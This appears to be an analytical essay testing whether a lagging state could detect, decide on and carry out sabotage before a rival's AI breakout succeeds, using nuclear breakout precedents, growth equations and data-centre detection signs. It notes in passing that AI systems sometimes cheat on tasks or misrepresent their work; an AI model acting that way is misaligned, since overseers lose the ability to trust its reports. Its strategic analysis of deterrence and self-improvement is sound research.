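# Can sabotage come in time? Detection, decision and preparation delays against a short AI breakout

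## What the timing condition says and where it comes from

The timing condition is a test for one kind of deterrence between states that compete in AI. A state that is behind (the deterring state) may threaten to sabotage the project of the state that is ahead (the leading state). It hopes to keep the leading state from making a dash for a decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to let its owner dominate every rival. The threat can stop a dash only if the deterring state can notice the dash, decide to act and carry out the sabotage before the dash succeeds.

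Suppose the leading state begins a dash on 1 January 2028 that needs twelve months. The deterring state has convincing evidence on 1 May, its leaders give the order on 1 June, its services finish preparing on 1 August, and the sabotage takes effect on 15 August. The dash would have succeeded on 1 January 2029, so the sabotage comes four and a half months early. Now suppose the dash needs only six months and the deterring state moves exactly as before. The leading state succeeds on 1 July, six weeks before the sabotage takes effect, even though the deterring state has known about the dash for two months and its leaders gave the order a month earlier.

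### The threat of sabotage

The best-known version of the threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, introduced in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) In its account, a state that built such a system could dominate all others if it kept control and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it didn't. Because both outcomes threaten rivals' survival, they will try to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that understands this must assume that "competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", and so has good reason not to start.

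The idea of attacking data centres to hold AI back is a little older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* for a moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it already describes the situation between the AI powers, and that those powers only have to recognise it. They write mostly about the United States and China. MIRI's critique of the proposal, *Refining MAIM* (2025), interprets it as meaning that each government both deters the other and is under threat itself. At any moment, though, one is probably closer to the decisive capability, and the test is whether the other could stop it.

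Hendrycks and colleagues arrange acts of sabotage as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which sets the project back, perhaps without its owners knowing why. Next come overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Escalating in steps gives the leading state chances to back down, but it also takes time. MIRI points out that the deterring state may have to try the milder measures just to learn whether they are enough. A state that goes up one rung at a time makes several responses in a row, and only the one that stops the dash counts for timing.

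The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can still retaliate after absorbing an attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe MAIM as preemption, in which a state sabotages a project because it sees a threat coming, even if no one has attacked. They compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Because the sabotage is preemptive, they argue, the threat of it can deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. This is a fair answer to critics who had judged MAIM by the standards of retaliation, but preemption leaves less time to act. A missile submarine can inflict about the same punishment an hour or a week after an attack, while sabotage that comes a week late may be useless.

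### Why denial has a deadline

Deterrence theorists have called this the difference between punishment and denial since the early 1960s. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, traces the terms to the strategist Glenn Snyder. A state deters by punishment when it threatens to inflict losses far greater than anything the aggressor could gain, and by denial when it threatens to make the attempt fail. In MIRI's examples, threatening an invader with sanctions is punishment, and arming the country it might invade is denial.

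Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Only the top rung, which involves attacks on assets unrelated to AI, is punishment.

Denial has a deadline because it works by disabling the project before the leading state gets the capability. Once that state has the capability and can use it, destroying the machines that produced it denies very little. Punishment ordinarily has no such deadline. Sanctions, for example, can begin months after an invasion and still hurt. A decisive AI capability may be an exception. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, and a state that can do that has little to fear from any other punishment. If they are right, a deterring state that misses the deadline for denial has probably also missed its chance to punish.

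Drawing on the wider literature, MIRI adds that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but that it may carry too little weight unless it can all but guarantee failure. A threat that would often arrive late falls well short of that. (Whether a threat that would arrive in time is also enough to deter depends on how much damage it does and how large the prize is.)

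### Breakout time in nuclear safeguards

Barnett and Scher (2025) give the most direct statement of the requirement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication. States must be able to detect dangerous AI development and respond to it in less than any single country's breakout time, which they define as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where experts have worked on much the same calculation for about half a century.

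The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that no state diverts their material to weapons. Its standard safeguards document calls for "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection, but does not define "timely". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977, after several years of work, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

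Behind the numbers is an estimate of conversion time: how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Detection should take about as long as conversion and no longer. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these figures for states where the agency has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
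|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times rest on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The times therefore include only the work that it cannot do in advance. Cochran found the shortest figure reasonable because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

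He complained that the goals compare detection time with breakout time and leave no time for a response. A state can turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, so an inspector who meets the one-month goal may be reporting parts that already exist. Even detection within ten days would be too late, because the agency's staff could not write their report, and its board could not take the matter to the UN Security Council, before the parts were finished. The IAEA's 2022 edition defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon. Its example covers all the time from diversion to the end of the path, so the definition still leaves no time for a response.

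The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to lengthen the country's breakout time, the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. In April of that year, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put it at two to three months. The deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the two limits together produced the extra months.

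The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the Obama administration's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By that October, Secretary of State John Kerry was presenting one year as the standard for the talks. The assumption was that a year would be long enough to detect a breakout, impose sanctions and, if they failed, carry out a military strike. The Wisconsin Project doubted that sanctions would work within a year, so in its view the benchmark rested on the threat of force.

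Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) that the breakout time an agreement allows has to cover detection time plus action time. If Iran broke the deal openly, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the agency's board would need another one or two weeks to take formal action. If Iran broke it secretly, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples would take another month. By his figures, that left three or four months to act.

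Other critics thought the political steps would use up even a full year. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh, in *The Iran Time Bomb* (2015), warned that months could pass before the director of national intelligence felt sure enough to take a case to the president, and that Iranian stalling and Security Council quarrels would follow. Emily Landau made a similar case in *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (The National Interest, 2014), which divides the response into detection, decision and action. These views were never tested, so they remain informed guesses about how governments behave. Even people who knew the process well disagreed about whether twelve months was plenty or too little.

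### What carries over to AI

The same sum applies to AI, and so does the pessimistic choice of when to start the clock. A leading state can openly buy chips, build data centres and test its methods within whatever limits apply, leaving for the dash only what it cannot do in advance.

Iran's breakout time was measured to the point where it would have roughly 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, well short of a working bomb. That much uranium is far easier to move and hide than an enrichment plant, so a strike on the plant after that point might come too late. An AI breakout could likewise become too late to stop before anyone uses the new capability, if by then the result can survive the loss of the data centre that produced it.

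Agreements can also lengthen a breakout. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as Iran gave up centrifuges under its nuclear deal. But the added time can be lost. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed over a thousand advanced centrifuges, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) judged that Iran could conceivably produce a weapon's worth of material in a few months.

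The arithmetic of nuclear breakout does not carry over to AI. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and producing one weapon's worth of uranium from natural ore takes about 5,000 of them. According to the Washington Institute fact sheet, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges in 2015, each providing roughly one unit a year, so it would have needed six to seven months. Twice the machines would take about half the time. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent cut the estimate for the 9,000 machines to three months because much of the work was already done, but enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment.

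AI speeds up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all AI research and development and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

As a toy example, take a path of twelve equal steps and a project that starts at one step a month. At a constant pace the path takes twelve months, and a rule that stops everyone at the sixth step leaves six months of warning. If the pace instead doubles after every three steps, the whole path takes a little over five and a half months, and only about five weeks remain after the sixth step. A permitted level of AI can therefore seem well short of the danger and still leave very little time. Barnett and Scher likewise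 argue that where AI systems can already automate AI research, breakout time may be very short even with limited computing power, and states might have to delete those systems to regain the time. How fast a recursion would run is disputed, with estimates ranging from days or weeks to years.

In practice, an AI dash is also harder to measure than a nuclear one, because AI has no equivalent of the separative work unit and no final quantity of material to weigh. It is also harder to say when an AI dash begins. Iran could blur the line by letting its uranium stock grow gradually, which Heinonen called a "creep-out". MIRI expects the same tactic in AI, where the line is already blurred because the help that AI gives researchers grows smoothly from one model to the next. The balance of power differs too. Iran had no nuclear weapons and faced a group of far stronger states, with inspectors in the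 country. The state that would have to stop an AI dash is behind in the technology, its rival may well be a nuclear power, and no inspectorate exists to report on what the rival is doing.

### The inequality

Breakout time, B, runs from the start of the dash to the point after which sabotage can no longer prevent its result. Against it stands the response time, R, which combines four delays:

- D, the detection lag, from the start of the dash until the deterring state has evidence it would act on
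- A, the decision delay, from that evidence to an order to act
- P, the preparation time, meaning the operational work still to do when the deterring state detects the dash
- E, the execution time, from the order, with preparation complete, to the sabotage taking effect

If the steps run one after another,

R = D + A + P + E.

If preparation goes ahead while leaders are still deciding, only the longer of the two delays counts:

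R = D + max(A, P) + E.

The timing condition is R < B. The difference, B − R, is the margin, and the condition holds when the margin is positive.

Preparing while the leaders decide saves time equal to the shorter of the two delays. In the six-month dash of 2028, D was four months, A one, P two and E half a month, which add up to seven and a half months in sequence. If preparation starts on 1 May, alongside the deliberations, the total falls to six and a half months and the sabotage takes effect on 15 July, still two weeks late. Real cases probably lie between the two formulas, because some preparation can go ahead quietly and some needs the leaders' approval first. If P₁ is the part that can start at once and P₂ the part that has to wait for the order, then R = D + max(A, P₁) + P₂ + E.

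The clock starts when the dash begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. The time left at discovery is B − D, and A, P and E must all fit inside it. This is easy to forget, because to the deterring government the crisis seems to begin on the day the evidence arrives. If it discovers a six-month dash on 1 May 2028, four months after the dash began, its planners might reason that they have six months and need three and a half, when they have only two left.

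Preparation that a state finishes before discovery adds no delay afterwards. If the deterring state had been ready on 1 May, its sabotage would have taken effect on 15 June, two weeks before the end. The Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, made the same point about Iran while the talks were still going on. It noted that American forces were already in the Persian Gulf and that both the United States and Israel probably had extensive contingency plans, so air strikes could follow within days. It therefore saw little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months of breakout time. This argument holds for P and E, but advance preparation does not shorten D, and the argument assumes a quick decision.

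It is unclear how much a deterring state would have prepared in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a good deal of preparation, since intelligence and cyber agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Barnett and Scher worry that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time. They say the stability of such a standoff depends on how well states can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. Their list omits the decision delay, which critics of the Iran deal would have put near the top, although Barnett and Scher do ask elsewhere whether leaders would go through with sabotage.

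None of the five quantities is a single known number. Nuclear inspectors attach a probability to detection, and the IAEA's 2001 glossary used 90 per cent for a "high" chance of catching a diversion and 20 per cent for a "low" one. The timing condition needs a probability too. A 90 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within four months helps a deterring state much more than a 20 per cent chance, and a leading state that is willing to gamble will consider its odds of escaping detection.

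A negative margin means that sabotage would come too late to stop a dash, but a dash may never happen. The Crisis Group noted that Iran's nominal breakout time had been below six months for four years, yet Iran had not built a bomb.

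## How long a breakout would take

The length of a breakout depends on how fast AI improves and on which events count as its start and end. Suppose the leading state begins building a large data centre on 1 January 2027 and starts training a new model there on 1 July 2028. On 1 October 2028 the finished model takes over the state's AI research from human staff, and a year later its successors reach a decisive capability. The breakout lasts 33 months if it is counted from the start of construction, 15 months if counted from the start of training, and 12 months if counted from when the model takes over the research.

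### Where the clock starts

A breakout takes longest if it is counted from the building of the data centre, since better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) Large training runs currently take three months or more. But companies build data centres and train models for ordinary commercial reasons, and nuclear inspectors use a pessimistic rule that excludes from the breakout any work a state can finish in advance. By that rule, the count starts when the leading state turns existing machines over to automated research.

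AI could increase the research workforce at the leading companies from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the low figure would still be 20,000.

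The switch probably won't happen on a single day, though. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 1 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a marker for the middle of this process. It defines most of a laboratory's research as automated once doing without AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. A laboratory would reach this point before full recursion, in which AI systems do all the work, so a breakout measured from it takes longer. Only the laboratory itself could apply this test.

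### Where the clock stops

A breakout ends when sabotage can no longer prevent the result, which may happen before the leading state finishes its decisive system. Suppose that by 1 July 2029 the state has copied its best model to dozens of sites, each able to carry on the research. Destroying the original data centre would then only delay the research. The breakout would have lasted nine months from the switch to automated research, rather than twelve.

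A stored copy of a model is easy to hide, but doing research with it takes a great many chips. So copying ends the breakout only if the surviving sites have enough chips to finish the research. Delaney makes a similar point about theft in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence): China might not keep up with the United States even if it had the same models, because it has less computing power.

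The time for sabotage may also run out because the AI already defends its owner. Chan and colleagues expect that systems could become superhuman in a narrow field such as cybersecurity long before they do so in general. A leading state with such a system might block cyberattacks months before it had a decisive capability, while its buildings stayed as vulnerable to physical attack as before. Each method of sabotage would then have its own deadline, and a deterring state that relies on the mildest methods may have the least time.

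In other cases sabotage may work for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape retaliation too, perhaps because it could find every submarine or shoot down every missile. A cyberweapon is software and might be ready almost as soon as the AI that writes it, whereas a missile shield needs factories and tests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, because someone still has to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Delaney adds that states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside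 networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads usable.

If the leading state in the example needs six more months to build its weapon, the breakout lasts 18 months from the switch. But the extra six months help the deterring state only if sabotage still works then, and an AI that can design a missile shield can probably help guard the factory. Mazarr argues more generally against MAIM that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent the attack. A cautious deterring state would therefore rely only on the time before the earliest of these points.

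### From a tenfold speedup to an equation

In the MAIM paper's illustration, 10,000 fast AI researchers do the labour of a million people, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume, rather than estimate, that progress speeds up only tenfold. At that rate, a year of ordinary progress takes about five weeks. If a decisive capability is five years away at the ordinary pace, the breakout takes six months. A six-week breakout would cover about 14 months of ordinary progress.

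A constant speedup leaves out the feedback that makes a recursion worrying, since each generation of AI should do research faster than the last. Chan and colleagues describe this with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology. Write Q for the quality of AI software, and L for the amount of research labour:

dQ/dt = Q^(1−β) × L^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds research up, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Under full automation the AI systems are the workforce, so L rises in proportion to Q. Substituting that into the equation gives the rate of growth:

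(1/Q) × dQ/dt = c × Q^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Everything turns on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if β is larger, it fades.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, two researchers who estimated them from the history of three subfields of AI. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of Q therefore raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. At recent rates, software improvements alone double the efficiency of training in about four and a half months. In the model, the next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After nine doublings in all, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today and has reached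 the speed at which the MAIM illustration begins.

Diminishing returns could undermine this result. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1, and the central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a recursion that slows down.

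Nobody knows how many doublings separate the first fully automated AI researcher from a decisive capability, but suppose it is twelve, or 54 months of software progress at today's pace. With the average values, the twelve doublings take about 18 months. If the difference between λ and β is half as large, they take 29 months, and if it is zero, they take the full 54.

The figure of 0.39 may be too high. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reviews the same family of equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and gives λ its usual upper limit of 1, on the grounds that researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The estimate of 1.40 is well above that limit. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew along with the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. Those gains would be missing in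 a dash on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also list errors that could bias the estimates the other way, such as leaving out improvements made after the main training run, or treating one brilliant researcher as no better than several mediocre ones.

Computing power may limit progress more directly, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments can give misleading results about large models, though researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments. Data could be another limit, but in mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Much of AI research allows the same kind of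 quick checking. Biology and weapons testing mostly don't, which is a further reason to expect a gap between a decisive AI and a decisive weapon.

### How long one round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. In each round, someone designs a change, trains or adjusts a model, tests it and uses it to develop the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinite capability on a particular date if λ is above β. Ord proves that this can't happen with separate rounds unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, for example by halving each round. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the rounds without limit.

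The length of each round sets a minimum duration for a breakout. Four rounds that each need a three-month training run take a year, however good the researchers are. If the AI can instead improve an existing model at two weeks a round, four rounds take eight weeks. Ord mentions both kinds of loop, from better pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) to changes in the software around a finished model. Chan and colleagues think the faster kind might avoid long training runs, but they don't know how much improvement it could produce.

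A minimum time per round limits how many improvements fit into a breakout, but not how large each one can be. Ord shows that even if every round takes the same time, capability can grow faster than any exponential if each round's gain rises steeply enough with the level already reached. A breakout could therefore be short because it needs only two or three large improvements.

### Days, months or years

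In April 2025 David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, warned that a recursion might happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks had suggested that it would take months. Even so, Abecassis argued that a state that waits until its rival deploys AI capable of a recursion reacts at the last possible moment. Little would then separate an acceptable use, such as automated programming, from something like a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

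Hendrycks and Khoja took this to be a worry that recursion might last only days to weeks. They answered that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt". If recursion proves faster than projected, they propose that states draw their red lines earlier.

If a recursion starts at today's pace, the equation gives a breakout of more than a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. If the leading state has already automated most of the work and doubled its pace several times before the breakout is considered to have begun, the equation gives weeks. The two sides may disagree less about the speed of AI than about what level of progress marks the start of a breakout. Whether months leave plenty of time for sabotage depends on how long detection, decision and preparation take.

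Mazarr doubts that any such leap will happen. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, to arrive unevenly across fields, and to take longer than some advocates suggest, so that no single moment offers absolute power. He may well be right about the steps, but they could still come quickly. Chan and colleagues' curve rises from today's pace to ten times that in about 17 months, without any jump or threshold. Unevenness is the better reason to expect more time. Mazarr argues that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are complex and partly random, so even a very intelligent AI may gain less there than in software.

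Delaney points out that if AI takes off too slowly, a state dashing for dominance may never get far enough ahead to achieve it, whereas too fast a takeoff would catch its rival unawares. Dominance depends on the gap in capability, not on who is first. A rival six months behind a project that runs at ten times today's pace is five years behind in today's terms. At double the pace, it is only one year behind and may be able to catch up by stealing or copying. Delaney's middle case is a takeoff over months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American lead, barring a sudden algorithmic breakthrough. Rivals therefore have the least need to interrupt breakouts that take several years, though they could easily do so.

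### What the evidence of late 2026 adds

Most of these arguments were made before AI did much AI research. There is now some evidence of how well AI does that research, but more of it concerns when recursive self-improvement could begin than how long it would last.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks that skilled humans have also attempted. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would manage month-long tasks around September 2027 and year-long ones in the autumn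 of 2028.

Research also requires judgement that can't be checked automatically, and models do worse at this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

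Choosing experiments also takes judgement. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would work out and which next steps were worth taking. Better choices would ease the compute limit, because a project that learns as much from half the experiments is in much the same position as one with twice the chips to run them.

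AI systems have a mixed record of carrying out research projects. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers at a machine-learning workshop accepted the paper, although workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Perhaps AI is better at choosing the next experiment than at completing a difficult project. If so, the speed of a breakout may still depend on how fast humans can work.

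OpenAI's training records point towards faster progress. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each one predicts OpenAI code that it has never seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

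This shouldn't be read as a sevenfold speedup of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Such a burst would not continue. Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Two broad indexes of capability also show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, according to Techkoll's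 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The most direct evidence about the feedback itself comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the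 evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist's comparison of the two companies' records, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose similarly in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later, and AI researchers had little to do with it. If so, each company has doubled its pace once, and there is no evidence yet that the pace is compounding.

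Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that full automation of AI research will come much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A twofold speedup from extra labour without extra chips rules out the strongest claims about compute limits, but not limits that take effect a little later, which he had always found the most plausible kind.

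Forecasts of when recursive self-improvement might start also differ. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and they cite tentative extrapolations in which it can handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Neither forecast covers how long the self-improvement would last.

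### A range for breakout time

A defensible central range is six to eighteen months from the switch to fully automated research. The equation gives eighteen months for twelve doublings from the earlier pace. If software progress is already twice as fast, as METR's assessment of Anthropic might suggest, the same path takes nine months. Starting somewhat further along shortens it to about six. The range assumes that λ exceeds β and that no limit on chips stops the process, but nobody has established either assumption.

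Two years is a reasonable long case. It fits a recursion with weaker feedback, or one whose owner must still build weapons that sabotage can reach. A breakout could take even longer if diminishing returns dominate, but rivals could then probably keep up. The short case, six weeks, requires a high starting level. The table below shows how the twelve-doubling path shortens as the leading state gets further along it before the breakout begins.

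| Doublings completed before the dash | Starting pace, compared with today | Time left if the pace stayed at today's | Time left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 54 months | 18 months |
| 3 | just over 2× | 40 months | 7½ months |
| 6 | 5× | 27 months | 3 months |
| 8 | 9× | 18 months | 6 weeks |

A leading state halfway along the path has half the doublings left but only a sixth of the time, because the first doublings were the slow ones. The equation makes the reason exact. If the dash takes software quality from Q₀ to Q₁, and g stands for λ − β, then

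B = (Q₀^(−g) − Q₁^(−g)) / (g × c).

As Q₁ grows, its term approaches zero, and B depends almost entirely on Q₀. Moving the finish from twelve doublings to sixteen adds only about two weeks to the 18 months, whereas starting three doublings later removes more than ten months.

The model is also least reliable in the last rows of the table. There, the twelfth doubling takes about a week, far less time than a large training run. A six-week breakout is possible only if the AI can improve itself without such runs, or if the leading state has one nearly finished when the dash begins. If every round of improvement needs three months of training, the breakout takes at least three months, even from a very advanced starting level.

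Nobody knows how powerful a decisive AI would have to be, but in the model this uncertainty matters surprisingly little. A deterring state most needs to know how advanced its rival's automated research already is. If it underestimates this by three doublings, it may plan for 18 months when it has only seven and a half.

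## How long it takes to notice a dash

The detection lag, D, runs until the deterring state has evidence it would act on, which may be long after it first learns of the project. Suppose the leading state begins building a data centre in January 2027 and lets a finished model take over its AI research on 1 October 2028. The deterring state's satellites photograph the site from the first month, but its leaders would not order sabotage over a building. They have no stronger evidence until the middle of January 2029, when two informants independently report that human staff no longer choose the experiments. D, counted from 1 October, is three and a half months.

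Signs of a dash tend to be either early or clear. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Sign | When a rival could see it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a data centre | One to three years or more before the site is complete | Capacity |
| Power and cooling | Days or weeks after the machines start up | Whether the machines are running |
| Chip purchases | About three months before the chips are in use | Capacity |
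| Changes in staff and secrecy | Weeks to months after the change, sometimes years | A weak hint of purpose |
| Intercepted or stolen information | Days to months with a source already in place, perhaps years without one | Purpose, if the information is genuine |
| The models themselves | On release, if the owner releases them | Capability |

### Buildings and power

A very large data centre is hard to build unnoticed. According to *AI data centers*, the home page of a public tracking project by the research group Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the database. Low-resolution satellite images can show cleared land and new buildings, and they are available about every three days, weather permitting.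 Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, while workers install racks and cables. A rival that watches a known site therefore gets about five months' notice that new machines are coming.

Sharper images show the three features that, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch's analysts use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers use, usually to within a factor of 1.4, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects that this capacity will rise to the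 equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028.

Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives 15 per cent, based on data a year older. An intelligence service with its own satellites can presumably find a larger share than a research group that buys its images.

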